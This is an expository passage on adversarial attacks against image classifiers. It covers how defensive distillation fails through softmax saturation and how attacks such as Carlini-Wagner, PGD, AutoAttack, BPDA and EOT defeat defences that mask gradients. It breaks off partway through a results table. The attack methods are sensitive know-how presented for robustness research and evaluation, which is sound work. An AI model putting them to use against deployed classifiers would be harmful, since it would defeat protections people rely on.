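Distillation began as a way to compress networks: a small network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one. Papernot and colleagues gave both networks the same size, since they wanted robustness rather than compression. Their method uses a softmax with an extra constant T, the temperature:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ / T)

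At a temperature of 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more equal. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1, but 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330 at 100. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels with the softmax at a high temperature.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. These "soft labels" might give an untidy 7 a probability of 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1.
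3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the soft labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues expected soft labels to keep the network from overfitting its training images. They also showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes every probability less sensitive to every pixel. The fourth step removes the high temperature, but they supposed that the weights would retain the low sensitivity, though they said this needed further analysis.

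They tested the defence with JSMA on 100 images from each dataset. The attack aimed for each of the nine wrong classes, so there were 900 attempts per network, and an attempt failed if it changed more than 112 input values. These were the success rates:

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation, T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distillation, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
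| Distillation, T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distillation, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Defensive distillation changed accuracy on unaltered images by less than 1.4 percentage points. Papernot and colleagues argued that the defence would not start an arms race, because existing attacks were approximately optimal against any network.

### How the gradient disappears

The sensitivity argument holds for fixed logits, but training changes the logits. The training loss depends on Z(x) / T, so a network trained at a temperature of 100 can offset the division by T with logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner measured a mean L1 norm of 5.8 for the logits of an ordinary network and 482 for those of a distilled one, an 83-fold increase.

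At test time the network no longer divides these large logits by the temperature. Suppose that on an ordinary network the top logit exceeds the next by 10. The runner-up class then has a probability of about 0.00005. If distillation increases the gap to 1,000, that probability falls to about 10⁻⁴³⁴. The smallest positive number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores a zero. This happens for any gap above about 104, or just over 1 before the hundredfold increase.

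The softmax gradient also becomes zero. The derivative of a class's probability with respect to its own logit is F(x)ᵢ · (1 − F(x)ᵢ), and with respect to another class's logit it is −F(x)ᵢ · F(x)ⱼ. When one probability is exactly 1 and the rest are exactly 0, all of these products are 0. The softmax is then saturated, and its gradient gives an attack no direction to move in.

But multiplying the logits doesn't move the boundary between classes. In the two-pixel example from the previous section, the target trailed by 1 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂. Multiplying the logits by 100 turns this into 100 − 300δ₁ − 400δ₂, which is zero for exactly the same images. The nearest adversarial example is still 0.2 away, but the target's probability at the original image drops from 0.27 to about 4 · 10⁻⁴⁴.

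The original results showed signs of saturation. At a temperature of 100, the mean gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence of a smoother network, although they computed in 32-bit arithmetic, where numbers that small are at or near zero. They also averaged the network's confidence over the test set, counting each wrong answer as 0, and got 81.06% at a temperature of 20. The network's accuracy was 81.39%, so its confidence in its correct answers must have averaged about 99.6%.

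The soft labels seem to have contributed little to the resistance. Distillation at a temperature of 1 also uses them, yet JSMA still succeeded against it 91% of the time on MNIST. In *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, Katzir and Elovici (2019) trained one network at a high temperature without a teacher, then set the temperature to 1 for testing. They found it as resistant as a fully distilled network on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

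### Why each earlier attack failed

According to Carlini and Wagner, L-BFGS and DeepFool failed because the gradient of the probabilities was almost always zero. L-BFGS made no progress and stopped. DeepFool divides by the length of a gradient to find the nearest boundary, which it can't do if the length is zero. JSMA-F, the version that Papernot and colleagues used in their tests, computes α and β from the probabilities. Both are zero, so JSMA-F finds no pair of pixels to change.

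JSMA-Z works from the logits and has no such problem, yet it failed too. Carlini and Wagner blame this on its weighing all logits equally. If changing a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 but also raises the least likely class's logit by 15, the attack won't change that pixel, even though the least likely class has no chance of becoming the prediction. They argue that distillation magnifies this weakness by enlarging the logits. But size alone can't be the reason, because multiplying every logit by 100 also multiplies α and β by 100, which doesn't change their signs or the ranking of the pixel pairs. The distilled network's logits must also differ from ordinary ones in some other way.

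Carlini and Wagner could not explain why defensive distillation resists FGSM. The attack fails at first because the gradients are zero. Dividing the logits by T should restore them, but Carlini and Wagner write that distillation remains effective even then. They cite Papernot and McDaniel's short report *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), which does not mention such a division. The report gives only the result of the ordinary attack on MNIST with an ε of 0.3, where success fell from 88.03% without distillation to below 1.5% at a temperature of 100.

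Later results make the claim about division harder to believe. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, found that the images FGSM produced on distilled networks were usually identical to the originals on two of three datasets. When they took the perturbations from another network, the apparent robustness disappeared. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes a similar failure on a different CIFAR-10 defence, where almost every coordinate of the gradient was zero and dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make projected gradient descent much more effective.

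In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, a note from the month before their main paper, Carlini and Wagner (2016) also made JSMA work against distilled networks by dividing the logits by T before the softmax and taking gradients of the resulting probabilities. They also replaced the product −α · β with the difference α − β, and changed one pixel at a time instead of two. On an MNIST network distilled at a temperature of 100, this attack reached its target on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an undistilled network it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels, although Carlini and Wagner caution that they had tuned it for distilled networks.

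### The new attacks on distilled networks

For the main paper, Carlini and Wagner trained distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at a temperature of 100. All three of their attacks succeeded on every image. The mean distances compare as follows with those on ordinary networks:

| Norm and target | MNIST: ordinary | MNIST: distilled | CIFAR-10: ordinary | CIFAR-10: distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
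| L0, random | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L0, hardest | 33 | 36 | 24 | 29 |
| L2, easiest | 1.36 | 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| L2, random | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L2, hardest | 2.60 | 2.9 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| L∞, random | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |
| L∞, hardest | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.019 | 0.038 |

The table leaves out the L∞ distance for the easiest target. The paper gives it as 0.002 on the distilled CIFAR-10 network, which is about half of one pixel level and almost certainly a misprint.

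Large logits don't stop the L2 attack because it searches for c. If the margin becomes 100 times larger, a c 100 times smaller leaves the optimization problem unchanged. In the two-pixel example, the smallest c that works falls from 0.08 to 0.0008, and the attack ends at the same image.

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "has added almost no value", with their L0 and L2 attacks doing slightly worse than on undefended networks and their L∞ attack about equally well. This summary is reasonable for MNIST, where the mean L2 distance for a random target rose by 25%, but it understates the change on CIFAR-10, where that distance rose by 82% and the L∞ distance by 77%.

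The conclusion is fair as a judgement on security. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an L2 distance of 0.60 spread evenly over them changes each value by less than 3 levels out of 255, compared with about 1.5 levels for a distance of 0.33. Neither change is likely to be visible, and a defence that had seemed to stop about 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10 now stopped none. As a measurement of robustness, "almost no value" is too strong for CIFAR-10. It is also uncertain whether distillation moved the boundary that far. Both distances are upper bounds, so the search may have done worse on the distilled network, and the paper doesn't show how much the distance varies between networks trained the same way.

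Carlini and Wagner tested the effect of temperature on MNIST with networks distilled at temperatures from 1 to 100. The success of JSMA fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. The mean distance found by the L2 attack had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). So on MNIST, raising the temperature made JSMA fail without moving adversarial examples any farther from the original images. They report no such comparison for CIFAR-10, where it would have been more useful.

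### Attacking without the distilled network's gradient

An attacker can also avoid the missing gradient by making adversarial examples on an ordinary network and trying them on the distilled one. An example that barely crosses the ordinary network's boundary may not cross the distilled network's boundary, so Carlini and Wagner raised κ, the margin by which the target class must lead every other class.

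Carlini and Wagner began with two undefended MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training data. The share of examples that transferred rose roughly linearly as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. When they distilled the second network at a temperature of 100, transfer reached 100% only at a κ of 40. Distillation therefore made transfer harder but didn't prevent it. The paper gives no distances for these examples, so it is unknown how much larger the perturbations had to be.

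FGSM examples can also transfer to distilled networks. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes an attacker who can't see inside the distilled network and trains an undistilled substitute to imitate it. FGSM examples made on the substitute fooled the distilled network at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100, while FGSM applied directly to the distilled network failed. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade the original defence and proposes a modified version.

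Carlini and Wagner recommend the transfer test for any new defence, including one that blocks gradients completely. If high-confidence adversarial examples from an undefended network also fool the defended one, the defence has failed, even if direct attacks don't succeed. Failure to transfer doesn't prove that the defence works, since the two networks may have different weaknesses.

### Did it take a sophisticated attack?

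Carlini and Wagner present distillation as a defence that stopped weak attacks but did not stop stronger ones. Katzir and Elovici argue instead that much simpler attacks also defeat it, provided they are targeted. Their experiments used an MNIST network that distinguished only two digits, distilled at a temperature of 30. Untargeted FGSM and its iterative version mostly failed to change the label, but the targeted versions succeeded. Ross and Doshi-Velez had already found that targeted FGSM worked on networks distilled at a temperature of 50, for MNIST and two other datasets.

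Katzir and Elovici explain the difference between untargeted and targeted attacks with the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to each logit, F(x)ᵢ − yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for the class used as the label in the loss and 0 for the others. In an untargeted attack, the label is the correct class. A saturated network gives that class a probability of 1 and the rest 0, so every derivative is 0. In a targeted attack, the label is a class whose probability is 0, so the derivative is −1 for the target and +1 for the correct class.

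Carlini and Wagner's margin on logits has the same derivatives. On a saturated network, targeted cross-entropy therefore pushes the image in the same direction as the margin, so a simple targeted attack that uses cross-entropy also gets the benefit of the margin, which is the better loss.

This is hard to reconcile with the failure of L-BFGS, which is targeted and uses cross-entropy. The attack probably failed because of how it was programmed. A program that computes the probability, rounds it to 0 and then takes the logarithm gets no usable gradient, while one that simplifies the formula first gets the −1.

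Targeted FGSM works better than untargeted FGSM on a distilled network because the computer rounds tiny probabilities to 0, not because it has a target. With only two classes, "not a 7" and "a 1" are the same goal. If the wrong class has probability p, the untargeted gradient is p times the difference between the two logits' gradients, and the targeted gradient is 1 − p times the same difference, with the opposite sign. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, and the targeted version reverses the step, so in exact arithmetic the two would produce identical images. When p is rounded to 0, the untargeted gradient is also 0, and the untargeted attack leaves the image unchanged.

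JSMA-F fails even though it is targeted. Katzir and Elovici call it an exception because part of its calculation concerns the correct class. But the part for the target vanishes too, since it uses the derivative of the target's probability, not of its logarithm. An attack can also succeed without a target if it uses the right loss. Katzir and Elovici state that the Carlini–Wagner attack has no untargeted variant, but the early version of the Carlini–Wagner paper gave the attack's loss functions in untargeted form, and the margin on logits keeps its gradient in that form too.

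The choice of loss was therefore enough to break distillation. Carlini and Wagner found that L-BFGS stopped failing when they changed its loss to the margin on logits and kept the same optimiser. The more careful search helped measure the robustness that remained. On distilled MNIST networks, the repaired JSMA changed 36.4 pixels on average, while the new L0 attack needed 19 for a random target. Someone using only the repaired JSMA would have seen that the defence failed but would have overestimated the distance to the nearest adversarial examples by a factor of almost two.

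A non-zero gradient gives an attack a direction, but limits on pixel values may still keep the attack from reaching the boundary. So Katzir and Elovici's further claim, that no network can block targeted attacks without losing its ability to learn because training relies on the same gradients, doesn't follow. If the margin in the two-pixel example were 1 − 0.3δ₁ − 0.4δ₂, the gradient would be usable. But both pixels start at 0.5 and can rise by at most 0.5, which lowers the margin only to 0.65, so no image reaches the target class.

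The same mistake is still possible with newer networks. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained networks at high temperatures, without a teacher, and attacked them at a temperature of 1 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. They argue that an attack at this ordinary temperature shows a network's true sensitivity because nothing weakens the network's gradients. For a CIFAR-10 network trained at a temperature of 100, robust accuracy was 94.29% under untargeted projected gradient descent and 37.32% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Even 37.32% is probably too high, because their version of the Carlini–Wagner attack was weaker than projected gradient descent on the network trained at a temperature of 1, where it left 19.19% of the images correctly classified and projected gradient descent left none.

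## Why does measured robustness depend on the strength of the attack?

The two attacks on Xuan and colleagues' high-temperature network used the same perturbation budget, but their measurements of its robustness were 57 points apart. When two valid attacks disagree like this, the lower measurement is closer to the network's true robustness.

### An error in one direction

Robust accuracy describes a worst case. Let S(x) be the set of all valid images within the budget of a test image x, whose correct label is y. The network is robust at x only if it returns y for every image in S(x). For a CIFAR-10 image and an L∞ budget of 8 levels out of 255, each of the 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels, so S(x) has up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ members. An attack that takes 100 steps tests 100 of them. A network that is right on all of S(x) is right on those 100, but a network can also be right on those 100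 and wrong on others. An evaluation with an imperfect attack therefore counts some vulnerable images as robust, but never counts a robust image as vulnerable.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, express this with two averages over the test images:

true risk = average of [ max over x′ in S(x) of loss(x′, y) ]

measured risk = average of loss(a(x), y)

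Here a(x) is the image that the attack returns. Because a(x) belongs to S(x), its loss cannot exceed the maximum over S(x), so the measured risk cannot exceed the true risk. Uesato and colleagues call the difference between the true and measured risks the network's obscurity to that attack. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is 1 minus robust accuracy. A network with a true robust accuracy of 10% and a measured robust accuracy of 75% then has an obscurity of 65 percentage points.

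Ordinary test accuracy is measured on a random sample of images, which can make a network look better or worse than it is, but this error shrinks as the sample grows. When adversarial examples exist but are hard for the attack to find, the network always looks more robust than it is, and adding more test images doesn't reduce the error.

### Five defences under a second attack

Uesato and colleagues estimated this gap for five defences. They first repeated the kind of attack the original evaluation had relied on, then looked for a stronger one. They used 1,000 random test images, or 100 for PixelDefend, which takes a lot of computation to attack.

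| Defence | Dataset and L∞ budget | Accuracy, original kind of attack | Accuracy, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | 10% or less |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | 1% or less |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | 47% |

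The denoiser is a network that cleans each image before it reaches the classifier. It had won a competition against more than 100 attacks that had no access to the defence. Its creators tested it with adversarial examples made on the classifier alone. Uesato and colleagues ran a standard gradient attack on the denoiser and classifier as a single network, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

PixelDefend and JPEG compression also alter the image before classification, but their changes leave an attack without a usable gradient. Against these defenses, Uesato and colleagues used SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs. SPSA moves the image slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, compares the two outputs, and averages many such comparisons before each step.

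The SPSA results also show that measured robustness depends on how much computation the attack uses. On an undefended ImageNet network with an accuracy of 75%, SPSA left 29% of images correctly classified when it used 256 comparisons per step, 21% with 512, 2% with 2,048 and none with 8,192. The network, the budget and the maximum number of steps stayed the same. ZOO, another attack that estimates gradients, left 72% at the lowest setting and 10% at the highest. Someone who ran ZOO only at the lowest setting would have found an undefended network almost perfectly robust. The test covered only 100 images, but differences this large are not due to chance.

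Against adversarial training, the second attack, SPSA, fooled the network on almost no images where the gradient attack had failed. SPSA left 51% of the images correctly classified, compared with 47% for the gradient attack, and only 0.2% of the images withstood the gradient attack but not SPSA. Uesato and colleagues call this evidence "far from conclusive", since two attacks can miss the same perturbations.

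### Projected gradient descent

The gradient attack in those tests was a form of projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the usual choice for both testing and adversarial training. Its L∞ version repeats one update:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ loss(xₖ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π is the projection that moves a point outside S(x) to the nearest point inside it. In L∞, the projection is the same clipping as in iterative FGSM. In L2, the attack divides the gradient by its length instead of taking its sign, and the projection shortens any perturbation longer than the budget. With a budget of 0.5, a perturbation of (0.6, 0.8), whose length is 1, becomes (0.3, 0.4).

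In the earlier two-pixel example, the target class trails by 1 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂. Suppose an attack starts from the original image with an L∞ budget of 0.15 and a step size of 0.04. After three steps, both pixels have risen by 0.12 and the target still trails by 0.16. The fourth step would bring the total rise to 0.16, but the projection cuts it to 0.15, and the target now leads by 0.05. A three-step test would therefore count this vulnerable image as robust.

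Mądry and colleagues describe adversarial training as two nested problems. The inner problem, which PGD handles, is to find the allowed change to each image that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to find the weights that minimise the average of these highest losses. They expected the inner problem to be intractable because the loss has many separate peaks. To test this, they took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and started PGD from 100,000 random points around each one. The runs ended at peaks about as far apart as random points within the budget, but the losses at these peaks were very similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would find much better solutions.

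The conjecture is narrower than some later accounts of it. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack, and credits Mądry and colleagues with arguing that it can find the worst-case perturbation. But Mądry and colleagues had allowed for isolated peaks with a much higher loss, which gradient methods would rarely find. Similar losses also don't guarantee the same label. In a network with two classes, the label changes when the cross-entropy passes 0.69, so a run that ends at 0.67 fails while one that ends at 0.71 succeeds.

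### The settings of the search

Most of the evidence on individual settings comes from Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein's *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. They ran PGD with three loss functions and three step sizes on 43 published networks, always with 100 steps and five starts. The table gives robust accuracy, in per cent, for two CIFAR-10 networks at a budget ε of 8/255. One is from Mądry and colleagues, and the other uses bilateral adversarial training, which Wang and Zhang published in 2019.

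| Loss | Mądry: step ε/10 | Mądry: ε/4 | Mądry: 2ε | Bilateral: ε/10 | Bilateral: ε/4 | Bilateral: 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 44.93 | 44.83 | 46.46 | 69.63 | 69.10 | 61.03 |
| Margin on logits | 45.98 | 45.82 | 47.47 | 66.49 | 65.86 | 56.71 |
| DLR | 46.49 | 46.30 | 48.13 | 54.84 | 49.01 | 35.15 |

The nine results lie within 3.3 percentage points of one another for the network from Mądry and colleagues, but they span 34.5 points for the bilateral network. Even the lowest result for the bilateral network overestimates its robustness, because a combination of other attacks reduced the figure to 26.93%.

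**Loss function.** DLR, the difference of logits ratio, is Croce and Hein's own loss. It divides the margin on logits by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits:

DLR = −(Z_y − max over i ≠ y of Zᵢ) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the DLR loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change this, so a network can't weaken the attack just by having large logits, as distilled networks did with cross-entropy. The formula uses the third-largest logit because, with the second-largest, the ratio would be −1 for every correctly classified image and would have no gradient. Averaged over the 43 networks, the best fixed setting of PGD left a robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin and 50.47% with DLR. But cross-entropy was the best of the three on the network from Mądry and colleagues, so a tester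 can't safely rely on one loss.

The step size times the number of steps has to be large enough to cross the permitted region, as the two-pixel example shows. Beyond that, extra steps often achieve little. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports only a marginal drop in robust accuracy when PGD took 1,000 steps instead of 100. With a fixed step size, the loss usually levels off after a few steps, and Croce and Hein warn against judging an attack by its number of steps. A step of 2ε can carry a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other. This step size did worst on the network from Mądry and colleagues and best on the bilateral one. Croce and Hein suspect that the gradients of defences like the bilateral one are poor guides, so a search with huge steps works better because it resembles a random search.

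Most testers run PGD from several random starting points, as Carlini and Wagner did with their attack. Suppose each run independently has a 20% chance of succeeding on a vulnerable image. A tester who runs the attack once would record about 80% of such images as robust, while one who runs it ten times would record about 11% (0.8¹⁰ = 0.107).

This formula applies to each image separately. If half of the vulnerable images have a success probability of 0.5 and the other half 0.01, a single run succeeds on 25.5% of them on average. Ten runs succeed on 55%, whereas they would succeed on 95% if every image had the average probability of 0.255. Hard images like these are one reason very long tests keep finding errors. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) describes a CIFAR-10 network whose robust accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack took 100 steps.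 An outside tester who added 1,000 restarts got 52.9% on a subset of 1,000 images. Chance can account for about three points with a subset of that size, so restarts probably explain only part of the drop. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), restarts help especially with networks trained for robustness.

Restarts can also make a network look less robust than it is if its answers are partly random. A classifier that mislabels an unaltered image 1% of the time has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 tries. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness* avoids this by using the same set of random numbers throughout each attack.

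**Target classes.** At each step, an untargeted attack pursues whichever wrong class currently scores highest, which may not lead to a misclassification. A tester can instead run a targeted attack on each of several wrong classes. Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs with five untargeted ones, using DLR on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The targeted runs gave a lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 networks, including one where they lowered it from 48.41% to 35.93%. Some of this advantage may come from the extra runs. On MNIST, the untargeted attack usually did better.

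### Has the search converged?

Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of attack steps to check that the success rate does not rise, plotting success against the number of steps, and trying other step sizes. These checks detect a search that stopped too early, but not one that converged to a poor solution.

Croce and Hein used cross-entropy to attack the CIFAR-10 defence from the previous section whose gradient was almost entirely zero. They tried seven methods: PGD with three step sizes, the same three with momentum, and a method that adjusts its own step size. All seven gave the same robust accuracy, 78.94%, as if the attacks had converged, but a combination of different attacks lowered it to 40.22%.

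A comparison with an attack that uses no gradients would have exposed the problem. Such an attack has less information, so it should normally do worse, both on average and on nearly every image. On this network, one such attack left 47.99% of images correctly classified. Carlini and colleagues treat such a result as strong evidence that the defence hides its gradients. They caution that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound evaluation.

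How the loss changes during an attack seems to be no better a measure of robustness. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of PGD on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves, but differed more clearly in the step at which the label first changed. The experiment used one small architecture, 20 steps and at most three restarts, so it provides little evidence about larger networks. Durgule also concluded that 20 steps were enough because the loss levelled off, but the seven identical results above show that this inference is unsafe.

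### Combining attacks

Suppose a network classifies all 1,000 test images correctly. Attack A fools it on 400 of them and attack B on 350, with 200 in common. Robust accuracy is 60% under A and 65% under B. Together the attacks fool the network on 400 + 350 − 200 = 550 images, so robust accuracy is at most 45%. The combined figure would still be 60% if all of B's successes were among A's, and 25% if there were no overlap. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask testers to take the worst result for each image, and advise against combining attacks that are nearly identical.

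AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, combines four attacks in this way with fixed settings, so that the result depends less on the tester's skill:

1. **APGD with cross-entropy** is an untargeted PGD attack that chooses its own step size. It runs once, for 100 steps.
2. **APGD with targeted DLR** uses the same search on the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image.
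3. **FAB** is a minimum-norm attack. Like DeepFool, it approximates the boundary between classes by a flat one, and AutoAttack runs it on the same number of target classes.
4. **Square Attack** changes square regions of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It needs only the network's scores, and may request them 5,000 times.

APGD starts with a step size of 2ε so it can explore the whole permitted region. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous check increased the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved and the step size didn't change at the previous check. After each halving, the search resumes from the best image so far. If APGD halves the step size at every check, the step size ends at ε/128. On each of the 43 networks, Croce and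 Hein compared APGD with the best of six PGD variants for that network. APGD did better on 32 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin on logits and 35 with DLR.

### What happened to the published scores

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic networks. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, and the original evaluation had used a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 steps. Some of the smallest differences may not mean much, because certain papers had used only part of the test set. They also tested nine cases of randomised defences, and all nine scores fell, seven of them by more than 10 points.

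The table lists eight CIFAR-10 networks in order of their published scores, at an L∞ budget of either 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Published robust accuracy | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation training | 90.25 | 68.7 | 36.45 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.82 | 66.9 | 26.93 |
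| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 89.69 | 62.5 | 59.53 |
| Feature-scattering adversarial training | 89.98 | 60.6 | 36.64 |
| Local linearization | 86.28 | 52.81 | 52.84 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 52.4 | 18.50 |
| Adversarial training with PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 |
| Replacement for the softmax cross-entropy loss | 93.52 | 31.4 | 0.00 |

The weak attacks inflated the scores and also produced the wrong ranking of the defences. The network from Mądry and colleagues ranks seventh by published score but third under AutoAttack, ahead of four later defences with higher published scores.

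Three of the networks that lost more than 20 points are also labelled as adversarial training, so the label does not guarantee that a score will hold, although these three did keep some robustness. The defence in the last row also has a version with adversarial training, whose score fell from 55.0% to 43.48%, while the version without it fell to zero.

Using four attacks helped mainly because they fail on different networks. On the defence in the last row, APGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% of images correctly classified, while targeted DLR left none. Combining successes on different images helped much less than in the example with attacks A and B. The combined result was more than one percentage point below that of the best single attack on only 5 of the 49 networks.

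For one MNIST network, AutoAttack's result can be checked against a proof that robust accuracy is at least 93.32% at an L∞ budget of 0.3. The published attack result was 96.38%, and AutoAttack lowered it to 93.96%. The true robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.64 points below AutoAttack's estimate.

Measured robustness can be much further off on other networks. On the k-winners-take-all defence, Square Attack alone left 20.44% of images correctly classified. When Croce and Hein doubled its number of queries and ran it from ten random starts, it left 8.0%, though on only 500 images. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that covered more than 120 defended networks by 2022, also allows for stronger attacks by listing each network's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best known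 accuracy (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022).

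## What if the defence itself misleads the attack?

AutoAttack left the k-winners-take-all defence with a robust accuracy of 18.50%. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reduced the accuracy of a version of the same defence to 0.16% with an attack written for it. Running a standard attack for longer had not worked, because the network's gradients pointed in useless directions.

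A defence can make gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. Defensive distillation did this by accident, because rounding turned gradients to zero. The usual response is an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence.

### Gradients that lead nowhere

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses "obfuscated gradients" to mean masking that follows from a defence's design. It distinguishes three types: shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

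Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step with no useful derivative. In the earlier two-pixel image, both pixels start at 0.5 and the target class trails by 1 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel now has no effect on the output, so the gradient of the Carlini–Wagner loss is zero. Only the distance term is left, and it is already at its minimum, so the attack returns the original image whether it runs for 10 steps or 10,000. A larger c doesn't help because it multiplies a gradient of zero.

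Yet the rounding makes the network less robust. If the two pixels rise by slightly more than 0.05 and 0.15, they round to 0.6 and 0.7, and the target leads by 0.1. This change has a length of about 0.16, whereas fooling the network without the defence takes a change of length 0.2.

The standard remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attack computes the network's output with the real defence in place. When it works backwards to find the gradient, it replaces the troublesome step with a smooth function that gives similar results. If the step is a preprocessor g that changes the image only slightly, the identity function will do:

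∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

In the example, this gives the margin a gradient of (−3, −4). Each step of length 0.05 moves the input by (0.03, 0.04). The margin is still 1 after one step, 0.3 after two and three, and −0.1 after four. Athalye and colleagues use the approximation only on the backward pass. When they used it on the forward pass too, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

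Stochastic gradients come from defences that add randomness at test time, for example by resizing each image at random. Each gradient then describes one random draw, while the classifier's final answer depends on another. Suppose the gradient for a pixel is +1 in 60% of draws and −1 in the rest. An attack that uses one draw per step moves this pixel the wrong way 40% of the time, so many of its steps cancel out. The average of 101 draws has the right sign about 98% of the time. Expectation over transformation (EOT) does this averaging at every step:

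∇ E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(tᵢ(x))

Here t₁ to tₙ are random draws of the defence's transformation. Averaging finished perturbations is no substitute for averaging during the attack. The paper on Mixup inference, a defence that blends each input with other images at random, averaged the finished perturbations from several attacks. Tramèr and colleagues object that an average of ineffective perturbations is unlikely to be much better than any one of them.

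Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence runs a long loop before it classifies the image. The gradient through the loop is a product with one factor per round, so after 50 rounds, factors of 0.5 give about 10⁻¹⁵ and factors of 2 give about 10¹⁵. BPDA can skip the loop on the backward pass. Alternatively, the attack can use a change of variables x = h(z) and search over z, where h produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged.

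### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. One was a detection method that its creators did not intend as a defence. The attacks stayed within the perturbation budget that each paper stated. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The table gives robust accuracy for the five cases with comparable figures.

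| Defence | Dataset | Original evaluation | New attack | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% | BPDA |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% | BPDA |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% | BPDA and EOT |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | EOT |
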